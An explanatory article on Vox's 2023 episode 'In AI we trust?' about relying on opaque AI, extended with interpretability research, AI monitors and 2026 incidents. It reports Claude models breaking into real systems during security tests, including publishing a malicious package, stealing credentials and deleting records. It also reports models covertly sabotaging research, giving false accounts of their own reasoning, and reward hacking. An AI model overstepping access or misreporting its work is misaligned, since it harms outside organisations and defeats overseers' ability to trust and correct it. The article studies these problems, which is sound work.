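# "In AI we trust?", the 2023 Unexplainable episode on relying on AI that nobody understands

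## What is the episode, and who made it?

"In AI we trust?" is the second half of Vox's two-part podcast series *The Black Box*, about how little researchers understand of the artificial intelligence (AI) systems they build. Vox, an American news organisation, released it on 19 July 2023 as an episode of *Unexplainable*, its weekly show about open questions in science. The episode, which lasts just under 31 minutes, is about how people can make sure that AI does what they want, in the way they want, and what happens if they cannot.

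A *black box* is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings nobody can explain. The series' main example is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had released less than eight months earlier. Anyone could type in a question and read the answer, but the engineers who had trained the system could not explain how it produced that answer. The first part is about this gap in knowledge. The second is about companies, governments and armies that hand decisions to such systems anyway. Its host thinks the most likely catastrophe has much more to do with people who come to depend on advice they cannot check than with a machine that turns on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films.

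### Makers and speakers

Noam Hassenfeld made both parts. In the closing credits of the second, he names himself as its reporter, producer and composer. Brian Resnick and Katherine Wells edited that part with help from Meradith Hoddinott, and Tien Nguyen checked the facts. Hassenfeld also hosts the show and co-created it, according to his Aspen Ideas biography, *Noam Hassenfeld*.

Byrd Pinkerton, a reporter and producer on the four-person team behind Vox's *Unexplainable*, helped edit the first part of the episode, according to the credits of Noam Hassenfeld's *We don't know how AI works* (2023), a rebroadcast of that part. In the second part, Pinkerton appears only as a character in a joke at the very end of the credits. People sometimes mistakenly attribute the episode to Pinkerton, perhaps because the podcast directory Podchaser bills *Unexplainable* as "featuring Noam Hassenfeld and Byrd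 Pinkerton".

The rebroadcast aired on 1 September 2023 on *Today, Explained*, Vox's daily news podcast. Vox ran the second part there too, under the title "...We're trusting it anyway", so the two new titles make one sentence.

In the second part, Hassenfeld interviews two people, both colleagues at Vox. Kelsey Piper explains why organisations adopt AI and what could go wrong. Sigal Samuel, who writes about AI and ethics, talks about remedies. The other experts speak in recordings from elsewhere. One is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who describes an experiment in a talk at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. This is probably the talk on AI safety and cybersecurity listed in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Summit*. Amodei gave that talk while he was still a research scientist at OpenAI.

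In a clip about military AI, a speaker whom Hassenfeld does not name wants systems that soldiers could bet their lives on and "not be foolish to do so". The speaker is very likely Kathleen Fisher, an office director at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA's *How to create AI technology we can trust* (2023), which introduces a talk by Fisher, uses almost the same wording.

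The last borrowed clip is of Matt Devost, a cybersecurity expert whom Brooke Gladstone had interviewed for the public radio programme On the Media. In it, Devost predicts that AI will become good at assessing threats and that intelligence analysts will ask it to argue against their own conclusions. Hassenfeld used only this hopeful passage, though the rest of the interview would have helped his case. Devost told Gladstone about an uncomfortable moment at a 2016 hacking contest between machines, when nobody could explain what the machines were doing or be certain that they would keep to their objectives. He also expected the Department of Defense to insist on AI that can describe how it reached a decision in terms people understand.

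The choice of speakers limits what the episode can establish. Piper, a journalist, explains why companies and armies want AI to make decisions, but nobody from a company or army that had bought such a system appears to confirm or dispute her account. For the technical claims, Hassenfeld relies mostly on what he had learned for the first part.

### What the first part explains

In the episode, Hassenfeld talked to Sam Bowman, a professor who ran an AI lab at New York University and was also a researcher at Anthropic. Hassenfeld published an edited text of their conversation as *Even the scientists who build AI can't tell you how it works* (2023). Bowman had made many of the same points three months earlier in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), at greater length and with more qualifications.

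ChatGPT runs on a *neural network*, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules written by people. In the first of two main training stages, engineers feed the network long texts from the web, such as Wikipedia articles, one word at a time. After each word, the network assigns probabilities to what might come next, such as 20 percent for "the" and 20 percent for "of". The training procedure then slightly adjusts the numbers so that the network gives the word that actually came next a higher probability in similar contexts. This takes months and millions of dollars' worth of computer time.

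The first stage of training produces what Bowman calls "a really fancy autocomplete tool", but not yet an assistant. Someone who gives it an instruction may simply get more text of the same kind, because the training rewarded continuing the text. A user can get around this by writing a sentence whose natural ending is the answer, such as Bowman's example, "The translation of 'cat' in French is". Developers who want a system that follows instructions have to train it further. They can show it good answers written by people, or use reinforcement learning, in which test users chat with the system and vote its responses up or down. Reinforcement learning works on a similar principle to the first stage, but it adjusts the likelihood of whole responses rather than single words.

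Nobody writes down at either stage how the network should arrive at its output. Engineers choose the texts and collect the votes, and the procedure finds whatever numbers fit. Bowman compares this to growing a decorative hedge, which a gardener can plant from seed and clip towards the intended shape without knowing the plant's biology.

This leads to the two things that Bowman found most worrying. The first is that researchers do not know what the network is doing inside. Bowman contrasted neural networks with Deep Blue, IBM's chess program. An engineer can point to a piece of Deep Blue's code and explain in a few sentences that it works out what the opponent might play after a certain series of moves, but engineers looking inside a neural network see only numbers that go up and down. "We built it, we trained it, but we don't know what it's doing," Bowman told Hassenfeld. *Interpretability*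 research tries to explain what a neural network computes and why it gives a particular output, and in 2023 Bowman thought its progress was too slow.

Bowman's other worry is about steering AI systems. Developers can push a system towards the behaviour they want, but they find out whether this has worked only when they release it and watch. This is connected to his first worry, because if engineers could read a network's goals or rules of reasoning directly, they could check the effect of their training before anyone used the product.

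In the paper, Bowman writes that no training method available in early 2023 could guarantee good behaviour in every situation a system might plausibly meet in deployment, when people use it outside the laboratory. Larger models made part of the task easier, since a model with a better grasp of human language and concepts is more likely to learn what its trainers intended. But a more capable model can also better recognise the circumstances in which it is trained, and may learn to behave as expected only in those circumstances. Bowman suspected that such problems contributed to the bizarre and manipulative replies of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which the company had tested extensively before launch.

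It is also hard to predict what future systems will be able to do. A small network trained on text learns simple statistics, for instance that a full stop often comes before a capital letter. Engineers run much the same code for longer, on more computers and more data, and the result can rhyme, write programs or produce a passable school essay, though nobody designed those skills. A laboratory that pays for a bigger model is therefore buying what Bowman calls a "mystery box". Developers seem to have discovered only after training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, that it could learn a practical task from a handful of examples. People found only several months after its wide release that it did better on hard problems when asked to write out its reasoning. Models can also turn out to have abilities that their developers don't want. Bowman told Hassenfeld that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could at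 first do a decent job of guiding a layperson through building a biological weapons lab, and that OpenAI then spent months training it not to.

### The argument of the second part

Hassenfeld begins the second part by conceding that engineers do not always understand how their inventions work when they first design them, so a lack of understanding cannot by itself be a reason to reject a technology. But with AI, he says, researchers often cannot predict the outcome either, and they cannot steer it very well.

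This reply matters because people can sensibly rely on a machine they can't explain if it behaves the same way every time they use it. The case against trusting AI therefore rests more on whether people can predict it than on whether they understand it. Bowman's paper only partly supports the reply. Some things about large models are quite predictable. For example, OpenAI forecast a key overall measure of GPT-4's performance from small models that together used about 0.1 percent of the final model's resources. But developers could not forecast which particular skills would appear. A company that lets AI choose its staff also faces uncertainty about what a finished system will do with a case unlike those in its training or tests. What Bowman reports about steering is the relevant evidence on that question.

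The argument itself starts with the observation that AI can find solutions its designers did not intend. Hassenfeld's main example is Amodei's experiment, in which an AI learned to score points in a boat-racing video game by going in circles instead of finishing the course. This illustrates the *alignment problem*, the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue what its designers want, in ways they would accept. Hassenfeld blames people's expectations of the system, and likens using AI to making a wish with an extremely literal genie.

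To explain why anyone would make the wish, Hassenfeld cites AI's successes, including Google's prediction of the structures of almost all known proteins and an AI's victory over human players at the board game Go. Piper then explains why success at a game is a poor guide to how AI will perform elsewhere. An AI can suggest a brilliant Go move that no master would have thought of, and the move only has to help win the game, but an equally brilliant step towards a goal in the wider world may bring side effects and risks that nobody has evaluated. Hassenfeld adds examples involving a hiring tool, a self-driving car and a photo app to show that such problems occur outside games.

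Organisations use AI anyway, and Piper and Hassenfeld give three reasons. First, a company that has to screen thousands of job applicants, set salaries or decide whom to dismiss will pay less for an algorithm than for human judgement, and may accept some bad outcomes to save money. Second, if firms that use AI undercut those that still pay people, the cautious firms lose customers and shrink, and the economy shifts towards companies that let AI make almost all their decisions. Piper sees the same competitive pressure on armies, none of which wants to still be on horseback when the other side has guns. Third, AI may come up with answers people would not have found.

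Piper also sees the danger in that last attraction. She imagines an organisation whose AI gives good advice for a while. Its staff stop questioning the recommendations, even those that look wrong, because they assume the AI has noticed something they missed. An odd recommendation would normally make people check it, but they lose that warning sign if some of the system's best advice has also looked odd. They cannot examine its reasons either, because the system is a black box. The scenario requires a flaw in the system, no means of seeing it, and people who act on the output without checking it, all at once. The AI does not have to be hostile or especially intelligent. The scenario is Piper's conjecture, and the only precedent Hassenfeld offers for it comes from Go.

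After the break, Hassenfeld and Samuel discuss what people could do. They consider interpretability, then AI systems that watch other AI systems, and find difficulties with both. This leads them to political measures. Samuel takes the European Union as a model for regulation, and she favours slowing development or release over an outright ban on research. She describes herself as "reasonably optimistic" because societies have held back from human cloning and other technologies they thought dangerous. Hassenfeld is more guarded. He hopes that the companies, research institutions and governments that shape AI will at least stay sceptical of its potential, and he ends by asking, without answering, whether the risks are worth it.

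## Do its examples show that relying on AI is dangerous?

Vox's episode illustrates the danger with five cases: a boat in a video game, a hiring tool at Amazon, a self-driving Uber car, Google's photo app and an armed drone in Libya. All machines make mistakes, so Hassenfeld needs the cases to show that people can come to harm specifically because they rely on a system whose workings they don't understand.

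### The boat

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described the boat experiment in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They were using reinforcement learning to train an AI to play CoastRunners, a racing game. Most people try to finish the race quickly, ideally ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. Amodei and Clark assumed that a boat with a high score would also race well, so they used the score as the *reward function*, the number they trained the AI to maximize.

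The AI found an isolated lagoon where it could steer the boat in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way along the track. The AI still scored 20 percent more on average than human players, and more than any boat could earn by completing the course normally.

A boat can earn more points by circling than by finishing the course, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the course has 30 targets worth 10 points each, and only the three in the lagoon return after being hit, every five seconds. A boat that hits every target once and finishes earns 300 points. A boat that stays in the lagoon earns 30 points every five seconds, so it reaches 300 after 50 seconds and 720 by the end of a two-minute session.

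A bonus for finishing might not solve the problem. If the bonus were 500 points, a boat that raced properly would earn 800. But a boat that circled in the lagoon for 80 seconds and finished in the remaining 40 would earn 480 for circling plus the bonus, or 980. The designers would have to know about the lagoon to choose a bonus that worked.

This is *reward hacking*, getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In *Specification gaming*, a post for the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected about 60 examples from existing lists and other people in the field. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this behaviour to mistakes in how people specify tasks,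 not flaws in the learning algorithm. They add that better algorithms can make such mistakes matter more, because a weaker one might never find the loophole.

The boat therefore supports Hassenfeld's remark that the problem lies in people's expectations of the AI. It is much weaker evidence about black boxes, because nobody had to understand the neural network to explain what happened. Amodei saw that something was wrong by watching the screen, and found the explanation in the game's scoring rules.

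### Amazon's hiring tool

The hiring tool is closer to the decisions that worry Hassenfeld. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, described it for Reuters based on interviews with five people familiar with the project. The tool gave candidates between one and five stars. A team of about a dozen in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job type and location, and taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés.

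Amazon had received the résumés over ten years, mostly from men. The models learned to penalise the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to mark down graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", and gave little weight to skills that most applicants for technical jobs shared.

According to the episode, Amazon only tested the tool and never used it in the real world. Amazon similarly said that its recruiters never used it "to evaluate candidates". But Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires, though they never relied on the rankings alone, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. Dastin names no applicant who lost a job because of the tool, but it came closer to real hiring than listeners would gather from the episode.

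Amazon realised in 2015 that the ratings were not gender-neutral, and edited the programs to ignore the terms it had found. Dastin's sources said the models could still discriminate in other ways. The tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results looked almost random. By early 2017 Amazon had disbanded the team.

### Uber, Google Photos and Libya

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Hassenfeld says that Uber had left jaywalkers out of the car's training data. But the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigated the crash, wrote in its report that the "system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019). The software's designers either chose to leave this out or overlooked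 it, and more examples in the training data might not have corrected the problem.

The car detected Herzberg nearly six seconds before the impact. In report passages quoted by Streetsblog (2019), the investigators explain that the software never classed Herzberg as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. It kept switching its classification between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, so it failed to predict where Herzberg was going. It identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the crash, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. By then the car could not brake safely in time.

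The car also had an operator, whose job was to watch the road and the system. The operator had been on duty in the vehicle for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB gives the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because of a mobile phone. It also faults Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that seems to be working well on its own. The crash is more useful to the episode as a lesson about people who stop checking than as one about training data, which is how Hassenfeld presents it.

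Google's photo app labelled two Black people as gorillas. The episode cites former Google employees who thought that the company's data may not have included enough Black people. If so, the fault was in the data, as it was at Amazon. The label was insulting and plainly wrong, but Hassenfeld doesn't mention any decision that anyone based on it. The case therefore shows that an AI can fail badly, but not much about the danger of relying on one.

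In Hassenfeld's account, a UN panel determined in 2021 that an autonomous Turkish drone "may have killed Libyan soldiers" without a human controlling it or ordering it to fire. That wording leaves open whether the drone killed anyone and, if it did, whether a person had chosen the target. If the drone's makers had built it to find and attack soldiers by itself, such an attack would not have been a malfunction. Hassenfeld uses the story to suggest that armies may already be letting machines decide whom to kill, but it shows only that this may have happened.

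### Why people might stop checking

The episode attributes the spread of AI decision-making to low cost, competition and the hope of finding solutions that people would miss. Amazon's project is a good example of the first reason. One of Dastin's sources said the "holy grail" was an engine that would take 100 résumés and pick the top five, whom the company would then hire. Hassenfeld qualifies the point about cost by noting that investors were heavily subsidising systems such as ChatGPT in 2023.

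On competition, Piper describes what armies fear will happen if a rival adopts AI first, but she gives no example of an army gaining an advantage that way. For the third reason, Hassenfeld cites AI's success at the strategy board game Diplomacy and US military research on medical triage, which means deciding which wounded people to treat first. He reports that the Department of Defense hoped for AI systems that would "function more as colleagues than as tools".

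This last hope underlies Piper's forecast that early success will make people uncritical, even of advice that looks odd. Krakovna and colleagues give a reason to take this seriously. They place the upturned Lego block on the same spectrum as Move 37, a move by DeepMind's program AlphaGo that astonished Go experts and helped it beat the champion Lee Sedol. Both were unexpected ways to reach a stated goal. Only Move 37 was what the designers wanted, but the researchers say they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

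A game of Go ends with a clear winner, but a company that fires the employees an algorithm picked may never learn whether it chose well. Its managers could keep trusting bad advice for years.

### Bad goals or black boxes?

The trouble in these cases came mostly from badly chosen goals, bad data and careless supervision rather than from opacity, and people could explain it once they looked. Even if engineers had been able to read each system as easily as an old-fashioned computer program, the boat would still have gone in circles, because the lagoon was the best place to score points. Uber's software would still have made no allowance for jaywalkers, and its operator would still have been looking at a phone. If Google had too few pictures of Black people, someone could have found that out by counting the pictures.

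Amazon's tool is the partial exception. Its engineers found some of the words the models penalised, but could not be sure they had found every sign of an applicant's sex that the models used. A readable list of what counted for and against each candidate would have shown them these signs, possibly before any recruiter saw a ranking.

Hassenfeld could make a similar reply about AI in general, that a bad goal does more damage when nobody can detect it in advance. The boat's failure was easy to catch because the person who had trained it could see the boat on fire. Krakovna and colleagues mention a less visible failure, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to learn to grasp an object from human feedback. It learned to hover between the object and the camera, which made the person judging it think it had succeeded. Job applicants see even less, and critics of automated hiring told Dastin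 that candidates might never know an employer had used it.

Engineers who cannot read a system's goals can check its behaviour only in the situations they think to test. Interpretability research is meant to give them another way to find faults. In 2026, two much more serious cases tested both the episode's argument about opacity and Piper's forecast.

### Claude's break-ins

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and must retrieve a secret piece of information from a target machine. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected.

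In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 found a disposable email service and used it to open an account with PyPI, the public repository that supplies most software written in the programming language Python. It then published three versions of a malicious package there. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records.

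This partly resembles the boat example, because the models were told to get the flag but not which systems were off limits, and they kept pursuing that task. Anthropic found no sign of other goals and no attempt to hide evidence. It believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environment had been isolated as intended, and that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

But Anthropic found Claude's behaviour much harder to explain than OpenAI had found the boat's. In July it had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly called the internet a simulation in their *written reasoning*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. For the September assessment, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were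 real made little difference to its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The researchers also showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without what had come before. Those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic now thinks that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. It also concedes that its July report was too confident about Claude's beliefs. The company had relied solely on the model's own statements, which it had not yet checked.

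Opacity did matter here, because it left Anthropic dependent on thinking of the right test beforehand. It was not the reason the test environment was connected to the internet. Nobody at Anthropic had tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, and the company's checks before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. A later search through the training data found no single root cause. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it could build a test. In a replication of one such exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent.

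### The Minab school strike

Piper's forecast is about people following an AI's advice, which nobody in the Claude incidents was doing. The Minab strike comes closer. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, though officials have confirmed American involvement to several news outlets. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets.

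Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, relays a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials blamed bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much reliance on Maven. US databases still listed the school site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although walls had apparently separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Military staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

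Some users expected the software to flag old or contradictory records, but it is not clear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Other accounts give AI a smaller role, or none. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and others who blamed the people who compiled the target list. Albergotti also argues that AI might have prevented the strike by comparing satellite images or searching the web. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) recalls earlier American errors, including a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan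 that killed at least 42 people.

These accounts are compatible with Bloomberg's. Some people could have put the error into the database, and others could have missed it later because they expected the software to catch it. But CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, haste mattered at least as much as trust in a machine. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, so all of this is based on what unnamed officials have told reporters.

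If Bloomberg's sources are right, Minab supports the episode's broad warning that people may rely too much on an AI that is neither hostile nor superintelligent. It fits less well with Piper's more detailed scenario, in which staff set aside their doubts about a strange recommendation because earlier ones had turned out well. At Minab, the recommendation to strike what the records listed as a military site looked routine, and the reporting doesn't show that past successes had made the users trusting.

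To avoid the mistake, they needed to know which checks Maven performed, and Palantir could have told them that without anyone seeing inside a neural network. After the strike, the company added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some.

In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that the military's AI systems largely did what their makers programmed them to do, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Larry Lewis, an expert O'Connor interviewed who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, thinks it matters less whether a human or a machine makes a decision than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". The team at US Central Command responsible for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to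 one, Bloomberg's sources said, and nobody from the military's civilian-harm teams had reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

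## Can people look inside these systems, or use other AI to watch them?

Lewis's point about checking the answer helps only if people can check it. The episode considers two technical ways to do so and spends about a minute on both. Samuel names interpretability, and Hassenfeld recalls from the first part that it is a huge challenge. They then move on to *AI monitors*, AI systems that watch other AI systems and alert people to odd behavior. Neither speaker describes a method or a result.

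### Two ways to understand a network

In the interview that Hassenfeld published, Bowman described two approaches to interpretability. Some researchers look for ways to read the numbers in a finished network, so that they could eventually tell what a system is doing. Others attempt "interpretability by design", which means building systems in which every part has a meaning people understand. Bowman thought both had turned out to be extremely hard and neither was advancing fast enough.

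Understanding a finished network is hard for the same reason that nobody can explain a person's reasoning by watching neurons fire, and researchers have less intuition about what to look for in a network than in a person. Size is another obstacle, because a large network has hundreds of billions of connections. Bowman said that even if someone could make sense of one piece in a few hours, explaining the whole network would take every person on Earth.

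The way engineers train networks suggests why interpretability by design is hard, though Bowman did not give a reason. Training works because it can use whatever numbers fit. To give every part a known meaning, engineers must list beforehand the concepts the network will need, and nobody has such a list for everything people write about.

### Does power require opacity?

Samuel offers a more pessimistic explanation. AI systems can tell people things that would be hard to work out unaided because the systems are so complex. For the same reason, a lack of interpretability may be "almost inherent" in systems much more powerful than a human brain.

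Deep Blue, Bowman's example of an understandable program, counts against the strong form of this idea. It beat the world chess champion by examining far more positions than any person could follow, yet engineers could explain what each part of its code did. A machine can therefore outperform people at a task without being a black box. But nobody has built a program with ChatGPT's range that way, so Samuel could still be right about systems that have to handle all of human language.

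Complexity doesn't rule out answers to narrow questions about a network, though it may keep any one person from understanding the whole. A doctor can find a blocked artery without being able to explain the patient's thoughts. Similarly, Amazon's engineers needed a way to find out whether their hiring models were using signs of an applicant's sex, not a full account of the models.

Partial understanding is more useful for some safety questions than for others. Researchers can establish that a hiring model uses an applicant's sex without understanding the rest of the model. If they find no sign of this, the model may still be using it in a part they cannot read. To show that a system has no harmful goal at all, they would need to know that they had missed nothing important.

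### From neurons to features

The best-known method of interpreting a trained network starts with its neurons, small units that each produce a number as the network processes a word or an image. Researchers would like to assign a meaning to each neuron, but many seem to have several. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

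A popular explanation is *superposition*. If a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, it may represent each concept as a pattern across many neurons, so a single neuron takes part in many patterns. Researchers try to recover these patterns, called *features*, with a second network called a *sparse autoencoder*, which describes the first network's activity as a sum of as few features as possible.

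Suppose *x* is the list of numbers that a group of neurons produces. The autoencoder learns a fixed pattern *d* for each feature, and for every new *x* it chooses strengths *f*, none of them negative, so that

*x* ≈ *f₁d₁* + *f₂d₂* + *f₃d₃* + …

Its training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty, λ(*f₁* + *f₂* + *f₃* + …). The researchers choose λ, and a higher value pushes the autoencoder to use fewer features.

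For example, suppose two neurons represent three concepts, with the pattern (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "car" and (0.7, 0.7) for "dog". If the neurons produce (0.7, 0.7), the autoencoder could reconstruct this as a dog at strength 1, or as a cat and a car at strength 0.7 each. Both fit perfectly, but the strengths add up to 1 for the dog and 1.4 for the cat and car, so the penalty makes the autoencoder choose the dog. This is usually sensible, since most pictures contain only a few of the things a network can recognise. But if the picture showed a cat and a car, the autoencoder would identify a dog instead.

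Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts or images that activate it most strongly. To test the name, they turn the feature up or down and see how the output changes. Kevin Frazier and Josh Batson (2025) discussed two Anthropic papers on this work in a podcast for the legal site Lawfare. In the earlier one, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a Claude model. When they turned it up far enough, Claude described itself as the bridge.

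The later paper, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), also calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and finally to the answer. The researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Claude worked out the state before the capital, rather than simply recalling a memorised answer to the whole question.

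Even for short, simple prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the network's computation. A person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### A test with a hidden goal

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether such tools can find a dangerous goal, which tracing a fact about Texas does not show. They trained a model to pursue whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users would not want it. A reward model is a program that stands in for human raters during training. The researchers had given the model documents about invented quirks of these programs, such as scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate, and the model added chocolate to recipes.

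Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden goal. They had access to the network's internals and its training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and attempts to provoke the model into revealing the goal. The fourth team could only chat with the model and did not find the goal.

The experiment shows that people can sometimes detect a bad goal without understanding most of a network, and that their access to it matters. A company that rents an AI over the internet is in a similar position to the fourth team. But the experiment does not show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams could also search the data where the researchers had planted clues. The teams also knew that there might be a bad goal to find.

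### Ambitions and doubts

Amodei argued for much more interpretability research in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. AFP's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* (2025) quoted Amodei's remark that people outside the field are "often surprised and alarmed" to learn how little developers understand. Amodei described a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of models, and hoped for something like a brain scan that could reveal a model's faults before release. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

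A month earlier, researchers at Google DeepMind had reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that had not appeared in training. A much simpler tool, a *linear probe*, did better than the autoencoder's features. A probe multiplies each of the network's activity numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights using examples labelled as harmful or harmless. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

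Amodei wanted a scan that would also find faults nobody had suspected. A probe can find only what people have already thought of and can illustrate with examples, so these results do not refute him. But DeepMind's work suggests that splitting a network into features is a poor way to answer some of the questions people can already state. By December 2025 the team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks towards solving particular safety problems and measuring the results, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

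Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. It used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work, but over the past year it has put more effort into research that could help with safety within 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). This includes looking for bad intentions that a model does not put into words, and finding out why models misbehaved in incidents such as the break-ins of 2026. Researchers still cannot completely explain how a large model works.

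Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, thinks the field gave up on reading neurons directly too soon. The early evidence for superposition came largely from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the model's architecture, which looked worse because research tools were weak. Ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data. Cammarata also reports that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

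If this is right, it is the best evidence so far against Samuel's suggestion. Engineers made those architectural changes to help the deeper layers learn better, and the layers became more readable as a side effect. The work also weakens Bowman's point about needing everyone on Earth, since Cammarata proposes having AI agents run the experiments in large numbers.

But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and it has met with scepticism as well as praise. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in it. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, researchers still have to explain how billions of them together lead to a decision.

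### Who watches the monitor?

The episode's other technical proposal is to use AI to watch other AI. Samuel finds this "a little bit circular", because people would then have to ask how they could be sure the helper AI was not tricking them too.

There is now evidence of the trickery people worry about. Researchers at Anthropic have found transcripts in which models covertly sabotaged AI research when they objected to the experiment. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined a training pipeline. A monitor built from a similar model might also fail to do its job.

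But a monitor can be useful without being fully trustworthy. It has a narrower task than the system it watches, and people can test it by planting known violations and counting how many it reports. They can also choose an older, weaker model that is less likely to behave unexpectedly. If an AI agent misbehaves in one task out of 1,000 and the monitor misses one violation in ten, the agent will misbehave unnoticed in only one task out of 10,000, provided the two failures are independent.

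Samuel is in effect objecting to the assumption that the monitor's errors are independent of the agent's. Two models trained on much the same text, perhaps at the same company, may share blind spots, so the monitor might miss the violations that the agent is most likely to commit. In the worst case, one task in 1,000 would still go wrong unnoticed, and the staff would feel safer than before. Testing the monitor with planted violations helps only to the extent that they resemble real ones.

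*CoT Monitoring* describes how OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to watch a newer, more capable model during training on programming tasks. GPT-4o was very effective at catching reward hacking, and it did much better when it could read the newer model's written reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs.

So people may be able to rely on a monitor less capable than the system it watches. But much of this monitor's success depended on text that the watched system wrote. The circularity Samuel noticed remains, because people now have to trust what that system writes.

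### Can written reasoning be trusted?

Piper complains in the episode that AI systems are so opaque that "we can't even ask" them about the risks of a plan. Taken literally, this was untrue in 2023, when anyone could ask ChatGPT. But nobody could tell whether the answer reflected how the system had arrived at its plan.

In one example from the 2025 tracing research, Claude added 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When researchers asked how it had got the correct answer, 95, it falsely said it had used the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

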